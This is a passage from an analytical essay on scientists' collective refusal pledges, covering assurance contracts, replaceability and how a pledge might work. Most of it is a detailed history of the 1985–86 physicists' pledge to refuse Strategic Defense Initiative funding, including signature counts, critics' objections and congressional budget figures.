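# Collective pledges by scientists to refuse work, from the Strategic Defense Initiative to autonomous weapons and AI labs

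## What a refusal pledge is and how it could change anything

A refusal pledge is a public promise by individuals not to do, or take money for, a stated kind of work. Scientists and engineers have made such promises together several times since the 1980s. American academics refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. In 2018 AI researchers promised to take no part in building lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person making the decision. Staff at Google and OpenAI have put related kinds of pressure on their employers. Pledges now proposed for the companies that build the most capable AI models would commit staff to stop work only if enough of their colleagues did.

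Scientists who want to refuse work look for others to join them because a group is harder to replace and harder to silence than one person. Joseph Rotblat refused alone. He was a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had no large-scale bomb programme. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family. The project continued without him, and Rotblat (1985) did not give his reasons in print until four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project*.

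### Four acts that look alike

Collective statements differ in what their signatories promise, and press reports tend to blur the difference. From 2012, thousands of academics promised to stop publishing in, refereeing for or editing journals owned by Elsevier, a commercial publisher. A Guardian headline called the document they signed a "petition to boycott". *On the Cost of Knowledge* (Heyman, Moors and Storms, 2016), a study of whether the signatories kept their word, also calls it a "petition", a "pledge" and a "boycott".

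An invented case keeps the acts apart. Imagine a company whose engineers object to its contract for a border-surveillance system.

- Three hundred engineers sign a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract. This is a petition, a signed request that someone else act. If she says no, they can all be at their desks on Monday without breaking their word.
- Forty engineers announce that they will do no work on the system, whatever the company decides and however few colleagues join them. This is an unconditional refusal pledge, and it binds them from the day they sign.
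- Sixty engineers write that they will resign unless the company cancels the contract by 1 June. This is a threat to leave.
- Engineers sign a promise to stop work on the system once 100 of them have signed. This is an assurance contract. With 99 names on it nobody owes anything, and with 100 everybody does.

The threat and the assurance contract are both conditional pledges. The condition that turns either into an obligation is its trigger, and the two pledges differ in who controls it. Management can make the threat lapse by giving way, whereas only other engineers can bring the assurance contract into force. Real documents are less clear. A petition can hint at resignations that nobody has promised, and then readers have to go by the wording.

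Yoav Ravid, in an entry for the AI Alignment Forum, gives the general form of an assurance contract as "I commit to X if Y other people do the same". An engineer who would gladly stop work alongside a hundred others may dread stopping alongside three, and under the contract she never has to. But it doesn't remove the temptation to stay off the list and let the others take the risk.

The same device can protect signers' names. Cashman's *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes a letter that becomes public only when, say, 200 members of a university's faculty have signed it. If too few sign, the administrator destroys the list. Cashman distinguishes privately agreeing with a statement, signing it, and appearing in public as a signatory. A survey can show how many people agree, but it doesn't commit any of them to saying so publicly. An ordinary open letter does, and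 it exposes the signers even if there are only a few. Conditional release avoids that exposure, though in Cashman's model it helps only when a committed core will sign regardless, the threshold is achievable, and a group of that size is safe from retaliation. Signers also have to trust whoever holds the list not to leak it. They commit only to making a public statement, so all 200 can go on working as before once their names are published. Organisers of a work stoppage could apply the same threshold to both the names and the promise to stop work, keeping the names secret and the promise inactive until enough people had signed.

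### Replaceability

Replaceability is how easily a project can get the refused work from other people, other firms or machines. In the standard argument, a person's impact is the difference between what she does in a job and what her replacement would have done. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where someone else would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer who turns down a job at a petrochemical company does little for the climate if the next applicant would produce about as much carbon dioxide as she would have. On this view, a weapons designer who refuses prevents only the harm she would have done beyond what her replacement does. If the replacement has fewer scruples and works harder, her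 refusal could make things slightly worse.

The argument that someone else will take the job weakens the case for refusing, but less than it first appears to. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which had done much to spread the argument, apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for sometimes presenting it too simply. Sometimes nobody suitable will take the job at the same salary, and the post stays empty. The top candidate may also be a good deal better than the runner-up. Even if a refusal prevents only half the harm it seems to, half of a large harm is still large. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) points out that replacements come in chains. If a chemist fills the refused post at a weapons laboratory, someone else fills her old job, and the full effect of the original refusal includes every step.

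The effect of a group's refusal depends more on how many capable people remain than on how many refuse. Suppose a project needs 50 specialists. If 1,000 people could do the work and 500 refuse, there are still ten candidates for every post. If only 60 people could do it and 20 refuse, the project is ten specialists short.

### Four ways a pledge might work

The most direct way a pledge could work is by depriving the project of workers. In the example of the 60 specialists, though, the first ten refusals achieve nothing, because the project still has the 50 it needs. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called such a sharp boundary an absolute threshold, according to the course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021). An election has one too, since votes beyond the winning one change nothing. An assurance contract suits this situation well, provided that its organisers know roughly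 where the threshold is. If a pledge had worked in this way, we would expect to find posts that stayed empty, grants that drew no competent applicants, or managers who dropped part of the work because nobody would do it. If the project had filled all its posts, that would be evidence against the claim, however many people had signed.

A pledge can also leave a project fully staffed but raise its recruiting costs or damage its reputation. MacAskill notes that employers in morally controversial fields have to pay more because fewer people want the jobs. These effects need not depend on reaching a threshold number of refusals, and each refusal may add a little. Glover imagines a gang of bandits who each take one bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits eat everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each of them responsible for a share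 of the loss. The same reasoning should apply to small contributions that do good.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, explains AI researchers' early successes largely in terms of such losses. He defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI companies depended on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and could not run with minimal staff. Firms that sell to the public, such as Google, also had more to fear from bad publicity than a firm like Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. However, few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow, which would weaken their position unless demand grew as fast. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective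 Action* (2025) repeats his argument from scarce talent, but scarcity varies by labour market and year, so it has to be checked again each time the argument is used.

Evidence of higher costs would include a pay premium for the disputed work over similar jobs, candidates who mention the project when they decline an offer, and internal messages in which managers weigh the staff's reaction. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. This suggests employers had reason to take threats to quit seriously, but it isn't evidence that any employer changed course.

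A pledge can also influence people outside the project, such as legislators, who may not know what experts think of it. In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the academics who refused SDI money wrote that they hoped "to persuade the public and Congress". A refusal can persuade where an opinion would not, because the refuser gives something up. A promise to turn down money that one would never have applied for is therefore close to a statement of opinion. Drawing on earlier research, Belfield lists conditions that help expert groups sway decision-makers: the issue is prominent and still uncertain, the experts have access to the people deciding and can point to respected data, they arrive before positions harden, and they are more united than their opponents. Newspaper coverage shows only that journalists noticed a pledge. Stronger evidence of its influence would be an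 undecided legislator who cites the refusals when explaining a vote, or a committee that calls hearings because of them.

Lastly, a pledge may change the people who sign it and their profession. Science for Peace, discussing a pledge to weigh the social and environmental consequences of any job, argues that the aim cannot merely be to put someone else's name on the work. Weapons depend on knowledge built up by a whole scientific community, so a pledge addressed to students and scientific societies is an attempt to change what that community considers normal. It would succeed if signatories turned down real offers years later and people who never signed began to refuse as well.

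Heyman and colleagues provide some of the few hard numbers on how well such promises hold. They searched for what roughly 500 signatories of the Elsevier boycott in chemistry and another 500 in psychology had published since promising not to publish in Elsevier's journals. They could not identify 21% of the signatories and found no publications for another 19%. Of the full sample, 23% had published with Elsevier and 37% had published only elsewhere, so 38% of those who published anything had broken the promise within about four years.

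The 38% figure may overstate or understate how many signatories were willing to break the pledge. Many of the lapsed signatories were middle authors on a joint paper, with little say over where it went, and some may not have realised that Elsevier owned the journal. But Heyman and colleagues could not count papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected. They compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which a signatory does best if everyone else keeps the promise while she quietly publishes where it helps her career. I would not assume the same rate for weapons work, where the temptation may come once in a career or never, but the figure is a reason to doubt that signing a pledge ensures a scientist will keep it.

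### Why signatures and later events are weak evidence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, a petition in the sense used here, drew over 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories and heard back from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. This was a student project without peer review, and the people who replied may not be typical, but their answers show that not everyone who signed agreed with the letter or expected a pause. One signatory, Peter Reiner, believed that companies had slowed down after the letter,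 but admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

Reiner's difficulty comes up whenever a target changes its behaviour after a pledge. In *Cost of Knowledge update, Elsevier boycott one year on*, the organisers welcomed several moves Elsevier made in the months after the boycott began, including dropping its support for a US congressional bill that would have restricted open access to research. Heyman and colleagues attribute that retreat to the bad publicity around the boycott, and they may well be right. But the organisers also reported rapid progress by the wider open-access movement over the same year. To divide the credit, one would want to know what Elsevier's managers said to each other before deciding, or how a similar publisher behaved without a boycott.

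Evidence that good is rare. Failing it, five questions do most of the work of separating a pledge's effect from its publicity:

- Who decided? Somebody cancelled the contract or cut the budget, and that person's reasons, especially those given in private at the time, count for more than the signatories' account of their own success.
- What share of the people the project needed had signed? The denominator is often the hard part. Belfield found estimates of the world's AI talent ranging from about 22,400 to 300,000 people, so 3,000 signatures could have meant 13% of the field or 1%.
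- What did signing cost? A researcher who gives up a grant she was counting on tells legislators more than one who works on something else entirely, and has more reason to go back on her word later.
- Who could replace the signatories? This includes rival firms and machines as well as the next applicant, and the answer can change within a few years.
- What else was pushing the same way? A budget squeeze, an election, a technical failure or a competing campaign can produce the result that the signatories wanted, on a date that makes it look like theirs.

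## The physicists' pledge to refuse Star Wars money, 1985–86

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked the country's scientists and engineers for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". SDI, the research programme that followed, looked for ways to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. In the usual design, as Mandel (1986) describes it in *Star Wars*, satellites would detect a launch and fire lasers, particle beams or homing projectiles. The best time to hit a missile was soon after take-off, when it was easiest to spot and still carried all its warheads. Further layers would target the warheads that got through, which are hard to find and even harder to tell from decoys. Critics said the system would need at least 10 million lines of error-free computer code, and that nobody could test it under wartime conditions. It would also have to be nearly perfect, because a shield that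 stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would still let 1,000 through.

### Why the Pentagon wanted professors

In the autumn of 1984 SDIO, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, set up a branch called Innovative Science and Technology (IST) to offer research grants to universities and small businesses. Its director, James Ionson, said "People go where the bucks are," according to Steve Nadis's account of the boycott in *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of Science for the People. Robert Krinsky, in the same issue, puts SDI's funding of universities at $24 million in 1985 and $133 million in 1986, in constant 1982 dollars. IST recruited academics in the spring of 1985, and told potential applicants in a briefing document that the response so far had been "immediate and overwhelming".

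Many academics objected less to the grants than to how IST seemed to be using their interest. At a meeting of university researchers in March 1985, Ionson claimed that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports the remark and the angry reply from MIT's president, Paul Gray. Gray called it a "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement" and announced that nobody should take SDI research at MIT as the university's approval of SDI. Letter-writers in MIT's student newspaper argued that the jobs of missile and aircraft workers had swayed votes in Congress, and that the Pentagon now wanted professors to serve as a similar constituency.

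Ionson denied any such plan. That October he said he had only meant to show Congress good ideas that more conventional people dismissed as crackpot (Becker, 1985, *SDI director says Soviets have shield*). When he left IST after four years, a reporter asked whether the Pentagon had founded it partly to win support on campus. He replied, "That's garbage, absolute garbage" (Charles, *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*). His motives are hard to determine now, but scientists who read the briefing document could reasonably conclude that SDIO would count an application as a vote of confidence.

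SDIO also sent people to campuses. The Texas Observer (1986) describes an October 1985 visit to Rice University by Brigadier General Malcolm O'Neill, who wore a suit instead of his uniform. O'Neill ran one of SDI's weapons divisions and held a doctorate from Rice's physics department.

### Two petitions become one

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started the campaign at Cornell. They began arguing against SDI grants in May 1985 and took a written pledge round the faculty in mid-June, Physics Today reported that July. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started a separate pledge. The organisers later combined their efforts, and by November Physics Today was referring to a single "Cornell-Illinois petition". Despite the name, it was a pledge by the signers themselves to refuse SDI money.

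No arms-control organisation ran the pledge campaign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had its own statement against SDI, which about 1,000 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, had signed by the summer of 1985. Unlike the pledge, this statement did not commit signatories to refuse SDI money. The group also paid for newspaper and television advertisements.

Some of SDI's opponents at Cornell wanted the university to ban SDI research from campus. According to Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, they gave up the idea because political tests for research would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Cornell did require anyone applying to SDI to include a written statement that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. Scientists could still decide individually whether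 to take SDI money, and the pledge was a way to make that decision together.

Groups elsewhere wrote their own versions. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley signed a statement to Congress and the public, promising not to apply for or accept support from SDIO (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*). Twenty-nine atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, from professors to graduate students, made a similar promise, which LeBlond (1986) passed on to Canadian colleagues in *Letters*.

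### What the signatories promised

The abridged text that the American Physical Society reproduces opens with the judgement that SDI is "ill conceived and dangerous". These are separate objections. Many signatories thought SDI was dangerous whether or not it worked, because they expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overwhelm it.

The pledge then gives a reason to refuse the money as well as criticise the programme. Researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a project "of dubious scientific validity" just when SDIO was seeking prestigious names to win votes in Congress. On this argument, even a grant for harmless research does harm, because it looks like an endorsement. Weissman and Kogut later called the paragraphs about universities less important, and said that only some campuses, not including their own, had used them. Another passage, which Nadis quotes,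 warned that SDI money would restrict academic freedom and blur the line between classified and unclassified research. Signatories had some reason to worry, because SDI paid for university research out of a budget category that the Pentagon normally used for developing hardware. Ionson told Becker that that category was "just where there was a lot of money", and that the rules on secrecy would be the same as for basic research.

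Signatories pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which ruled out accepting even an unexpected offer from SDIO. They could still study lasers with Navy money, take any other Pentagon grant, or teach students who went on to work on missile defence. The promise was unconditional, and the published text sets no end date and no penalty for breaking it.

Signatories also promised to "encourage others to join us in this refusal", which became the most disputed part of the campaign. The pledge ended with the hope of persuading the public and Congress. In the earlier version they circulated at Cornell in June, Wright and Gronlund had put more emphasis on SDI's need for scientists' labour. They wrote that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", and that refusing money was a step towards halting it. The later version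 dropped the claim that SDI needed the signatories and relied on their refusal to influence legislators.

The signatories wrote "as working scientists and engineers" about weapons policy, a political matter. In *Discursive Choices* (2007), a study of the boycott, Rebecca Slayton argues that they crossed the boundary between science and politics while keeping to identities that existing institutions could accept. In her account, their choice of language helped them challenge military research on campus but also limited what they could say. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, thought the idea of a foolproof shield offended his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their morals.

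### Who signed

In an early count, over 350 faculty members and 700 graduate students and postdocs had signed the pledge, including majorities of six physics faculties, according to Nader's newspaper column *Reagan Doesn’t See Line Where Science Ends and Fiction Begins*. By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson. At Harvard, one third had signed. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 mathematics faculty had signed by October, according to the Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985).

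At a press conference in Washington on 13 May 1986, the organisers announced a much larger tally of 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics research departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut said that 57% of the faculty had signed at the top 20 physics departments, as ranked in the Chronicle of Higher Education. By October 1986 the total was close to 7,000. In early 1988 Nadis counted more than 7,000 American signatories and over 12,000 worldwide, including more than 3,000 in Japan. More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

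The 57% is a share of all faculty in those departments, not just those who answered a questionnaire, so it shows that refusing SDI money was the majority position in leading American physics departments. But it excludes most of the people SDI could hire. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, special assistant to SDIO's director, believed that only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed, and he pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research. He had an interest in playing down the pledge, but evidence from the organisers' own campuses gives his view some support. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had expressed interest in SDI contracts, especially those working on microwave and device physics and particle beams. At Illinois, the petition had made less progress among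 engineers than it had at Cornell.

### How many had anything to give up

Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, agreed that SDI was ill conceived and a waste of money, but he found the campaign distasteful. In a letter that Physics Today printed in April 1986, he argued that a promise not to take SDI money implies that one might otherwise have taken it, yet many signatories worked in fields where SDI research was extremely unlikely. He called it "surely hypocritical" to pass this off as self-restraint and then tell others what not to do.

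Ionson made the same point from the other side, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that the "vast majority" of signatories worked in disciplines that were "not germane" to SDI. Neither he nor Newton gave a number. Counting would have meant sorting the list by specialism, which might still have missed people such as a theorist whose work on computing qualified for SDI money even though her job title did not suggest it.

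Weissman and Kogut conceded a good deal in their reply to Newton, writing that nobody had claimed most signatories would have been likely to get SDI money soon. But they said many could have applied, themselves included. Kogut was looking for funds to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had consulted for the defence contractor Rockwell on infrared detectors. The Crimson, in an editorial supporting the pledge, also said many of the most prominent signatories could have used SDI money for their own favourite problems.

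How much a would-be applicant gave up by signing the pledge depended on her chance of getting a grant. In May 1986 SDIO's spokesman said that its university programme had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of the year and could fund only 10% of them. The average applicant who signed therefore gave up a one-in-ten chance, though a well-known physicist presumably had a better one.

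Signers also risked losing funding that the pledge did not cover. In July 1985, at his Senate confirmation hearing to become an undersecretary of defence, Donald Hicks said he was not particularly interested in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, even for basic research. A physicist with a Navy grant could reasonably take that as a warning. Weissman and Kogut thought that nearly all the senior signatories had risked irritating their funding agencies, their administrators and some of their colleagues, and that the junior ones had "drastically limited their options in the job market". At Princeton, the mathematical physicist Elliott Lieb expected that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers, and a younger colleague, Peter Meyers, noted that other funds were getting tight.

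These are mostly predictions by people on the signatories' side, and a list of lost grants and jobs would be better evidence. They suggest that signing limited some careers more than others. A tenured cosmologist gave up almost nothing, while a graduate student in optics, with 40 working years ahead of her, may have closed off a good part of her field. The list included 2,800 graduate students in May 1986.

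### Kogut's case, Ruina's objection and the replies

Kogut argued for refusal in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, published in The Scientist, a magazine for researchers. His overriding reason was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering "only imaginary protection from its consequences". He wrote that weapons in space would threaten a first strike and invite one. He also cited a survey in which 98% of National Academy of Sciences members in relevant fields judged that SDI could not effectively defend the population if the Soviet Union tried to overwhelm it.

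SDI's supporters disputed the strategic claim more than the technical one. Robert Jastrow, a Dartmouth professor who had founded NASA's Institute for Space Studies, argued that a partial defence would still discourage an attack, since Soviet planners could never be sure of destroying America's means of retaliation. He also believed the Soviet Union would build its own defence whatever America did. Gregory Fossedal, an editorial writer at the Wall Street Journal, thought it morally better to defend people than to threaten to blow others up. Jay Lawrence, the physicist who circulated the pledge at Dartmouth, replied that new ways of getting missiles past a defence would be quicker and cheaper to develop than the defence itself.

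Even if Kogut was right about SDI, it does not follow that physicists should refuse its money. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used SDI funds to study how to grow semiconductor crystals, research he could defend without believing in a missile shield. Newton thought that research on various aspects of SDI was neither useless nor immoral, and that it would be irresponsible of the government not to support some of it. If politicians misused a university's name, he said, the university could protest, as some already had. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, thought such protests were too weak. "No set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that every application would convey to Congress, he told Physics Today. A good part of the case for the boycott depends on whether Mermin was right that legislators would take applications as endorsements. If they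 could tell the difference, researchers like Shealy did little harm by applying. But Ionson's remarks in March 1985 suggest that he expected Congress to be impressed that thousands of scientists had applied.

Many physicists seem to have shared Newton's view of the research. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid the polling firm Hart Research to telephone a random sample of 549 members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%. Physicists could consistently support the research and still refuse to take part in it, but the average physicist's opinions did not require signing the pledge.

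Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once headed the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, had deep concerns about SDI's goals but objected to the campaign's effect on colleagues. He argued that university scientists should judge each other's work by its academic merit, and that they damage a fragile institution when they start judging which causes are just. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that informal pressure over what to study and whose money to take is harmful even if nobody asks the university to adopt a position.

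The campaign could answer the charge that it threatened academic freedom in several ways. It only asked for signatures, and Cornell's opponents of SDI had dropped the idea of a ban. Ballantyne, who had no part in the pledge, saw no real threat at Cornell to scientists who wanted SDI contracts. Francis Low, MIT's provost, said academic freedom let professors take public positions and also let them choose their research, provided that the sponsor did not restrict publication or access. And Hicks had openly proposed to steer money away from the Pentagon's critics, which looks like a more direct threat to academic freedom than a colleague asking for signatures.

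None of this fully answers Ruina's worry about pressure too mild to count as a threat. Ionson told Becker that a couple of graduate students had written to him after others encouraged them to take their names off outlines of proposed SDI research. He was not a neutral witness, but the story is believable. In a department where 53 of 73 faculty have signed, a student can work out what her examiners think. The objection applies to the promise to encourage others to refuse, not to a professor's decision to refuse money for herself. It is strongest when a signer encourages someone whose reference she will later write.

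Two other critics doubted that scientists should take sides, or at least so early. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, declined to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement because he had not studied the programme, and said that a scientist should "await the data". Nicholas Zumbulyadis, a reader of Physics Today in Rochester, compared the boycott to doctors refusing AIDS research money because the treatments might be imperfect. Weissman and Kogut (1986) replied that the analogy was false because AIDS was already killing people and might have a technical cure, whereas the best hope of preventing nuclear war lay in negotiations, which SDI directly conflicted with.

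### A resignation, a letter and a vote

In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from an SDIO panel on computing for battle management that he had joined earlier that year. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day. Parnas had long advised the US Navy on software and did not object to military work as such. He sent SDIO a set of short papers explaining his resignation, and published them later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that programmers would have to write the software without knowing what kind of attack it would face, could not test it realistically, and would have no time to correct it during a battle that lasted minutes. He concluded that nobody could ever justifiably trust the system, and that the United States could not give up its missiles in favour of a defence nobody trusted.

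Computer specialists had made similar arguments against missile defence in the late 1960s, when officials easily dismissed them as pessimists. By the 1980s their profession had more standing, according to a lecture by Slayton reported in R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?* Parnas refused alone, but unlike the average signature on the pledge, his refusal definitely deprived SDIO of someone it had chosen for his expertise.

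Scientists in industrial and government laboratories were closer to weapons work than most professors and could less easily refuse it. They had little control over their funding sources, so for some of them a pledge would have meant promising to resign. In March 1986, 14 well-known scientists therefore began circulating an open letter to Congress instead of a pledge. The sponsors (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986) included five Nobel laureates, the inventor of the Fortran programming language, and J. Carson Mark, who had led new weapons design at Los Alamos for more than two decades.

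Only people who worked or had worked in such laboratories could sign the letter. The signers told Congress that the administration had given a false impression of "virtually unanimous support" among scientists. They saw no prospect of making nuclear weapons obsolete in the foreseeable future, and asked Congress to limit SDI to a scale suited to exploratory research. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Labs, one of the sponsors, said the aim was to hold SDI to "what the Administration says it is—a research program". More than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories eventually signed, according to Science for the People. The letter was a petition, as this report uses the term, and signing it required less sacrifice than a pledge would have. But the signers included weapons specialists, whom SDIO could not dismiss as working in irrelevant fields.

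In 1988 the American Mathematical Society asked its members to vote on a resolution that the society would lend no support to SDI and that nobody representing it would seek SDI funds. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that about 7,000 members voted, nearly twice the usual number in elections for the society's officers. The share in favor was, by coincidence, again 57%, this time of those who voted. By two to one, members also agreed that military funding might "skew and ultimately injure mathematics in the United States". The SDI resolution bound only the society's representatives, so mathematicians who had voted for it could still apply to SDIO in their own names.

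### Scientists who organised in favour

In the autumn of 1985 neither Kogut nor Gronlund expected much of a counter-campaign. Kogut thought the scientific case against SDI was so strong that few physicists would want to argue publicly for space-based defences, even if they were willing to take the money. This proved too confident when Physics Today's *Some physicists speak out in favor of Star Wars research* (1986) appeared in January. A letter in the March issue, beside Physics Today's *APS and SDI* (1986), objected that Kogut and Gronlund might be right about Cornell and Illinois but not about physicists elsewhere.

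By May 1986 SDI's supporters had formed the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University was its acting chairman, and Martin Hoffert, who chaired the applied-science department at New York University, was its spokesman. About 90 scientists had joined, roughly half of them physicists. They included John Wheeler, one of the best-known theorists in the country, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. In a statement that Hoffert read to a Senate subcommittee on 9 May, the committee called it "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI hastily at such an early stage of research.

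The committee was confident that thousands of scientists and engineers agreed with it. It had no list of signatures comparable to the pledge's 6,500, though its members may have felt less need to collect them because the government already supported their position. The claim was still plausible. In Hart's poll, 54% of physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, but 29% took the opposite view.

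## What the Star Wars boycott changed

Companies did most of SDI's work, so a boycott by professors could not have stopped it. The General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, broke down $959 million of SDI contract money for fiscal 1985 by recipient in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986). Companies received 83%, the Energy Department's national laboratories nearly 7%, and universities 1.9%, or $18.6 million in 66 contracts. SDIO's contract records were incomplete, and Krinsky's estimates of university funding are higher, but even his figure of $133 million for 1986 is about a twentieth of that year's SDI budget.

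### Ten applicants for every grant

SDIO did not run short of professors either. GAO put the budget of IST, the branch that dealt with universities and small businesses, at $28 million for fiscal 1985 and $111 million for fiscal 1986, the year in which the pledge spread across the country. IST was then receiving about ten proposals for every one it could fund, so it could have lost nine applicants in ten and still awarded every grant, provided the remaining proposals were good enough. But the pledge was strongest in the best physics departments, and the people who refused might have submitted better ideas than the people who applied. Testing this would require comparing reviewers' scores from before and after the pledge.

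Marc Hairston, who was finishing a doctorate in space physics at Rice University, explained in the Texas Observer why sceptics applied for SDI money anyway. He asked readers to imagine an untenured professor who needs an expensive laser. The National Science Foundation has just rejected her proposal for the second time. She can try again and risk falling behind, or add a page about missile surfaces and send the proposal to SDIO. Hairston also quoted a professor who advised colleagues to take the Pentagon's money for three years and then tell it that the system wouldn't work. He wrote that budgets for pure research were dwindling as SDI's grew, which made refusal harder for anyone who needed equipment.

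The Los Angeles Times reported that in May 1986 neither supporters nor opponents of SDI expected the pledge to cripple it. Ionson, who was defending his own programme, said the pledge "will not have any impact on the program whatsoever". Gronlund was sure it would have some effect, but conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". Her concession is better evidence than Ionson's statement, because she had every reason to claim a larger effect if she could. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund 2023) does not name any project that SDIO had to drop for lack of scientists.

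### Names that SDIO could not use

SDIO had wanted academics partly because their names might impress Congress, and the pledge probably made those names less useful for that purpose. If an official cited a physics grant as evidence of scientific support, a sceptical legislator could now reply that most leading physicists had refused the money.

SDIO's relations with physicists suffered. Worden told Physics Today that the organisation had taken note of the signatories' "strong feelings". In April 1986 two SDIO officials, one of them Ionson, were due to speak about SDI's effect on physics at an evening session of the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington. Neither attended the session, which drew between 300 and 400 people. Worden said it had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI", while Ionson gave both professional and personal reasons. The quarrel may have embarrassed SDIO,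 but it had so many applicants that it didn't need to offer academics better terms.

### The budget, year by year

The pledge's stated aim was to persuade the public and Congress, and the budget shows Congress's opinion of SDI. An American fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so Congress settled the fiscal 1987 budget during 1986, when the organisers announced their results. The table uses figures from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, which cover the Pentagon's part of the programme. The Energy Department spent another few hundred million dollars a year.

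| Fiscal year | President's request ($bn) | Appropriated ($bn) | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 74% |

Congress refused about $10 billion of the nearly $40 billion that presidents requested for SDI for fiscal years 1985 to 1993, but it also nearly tripled the program's annual budget between 1985 and 1990. Both campaigners and SDI officials could therefore cite the budget record in their favor.

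The best evidence in the budget that the pledge influenced Congress is that cuts to the funding request initially deepened once the pledge was under way. Congress granted 67% of the request, down from 76%, in the first budget it settled after the organisers announced their results. Growth in funding after inflation fell from 85% in 1986 to 17% in 1987, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

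Congress was already cutting SDI before the pledge existed. In 1984 it cut the first full request by 22%. In May 1985, when Wright and Gronlund were only beginning to argue against SDI grants, a House Armed Services subcommittee cut the fiscal 1986 request from $3.7 billion to $2.5 billion. Its members accepted their staff's recommendation without a vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in ‘Star War’ Funds Request*. The House kept to $2.5 billion in both its authorisation and its appropriation that year, so the spread of the pledge over the summer and autumn doesn't seem to have affected that figure. Congress made its deepest cut in 1990, in the fiscal 1991 budget, four years after the pledge had gathered most of its signatures.

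### The reasons legislators gave

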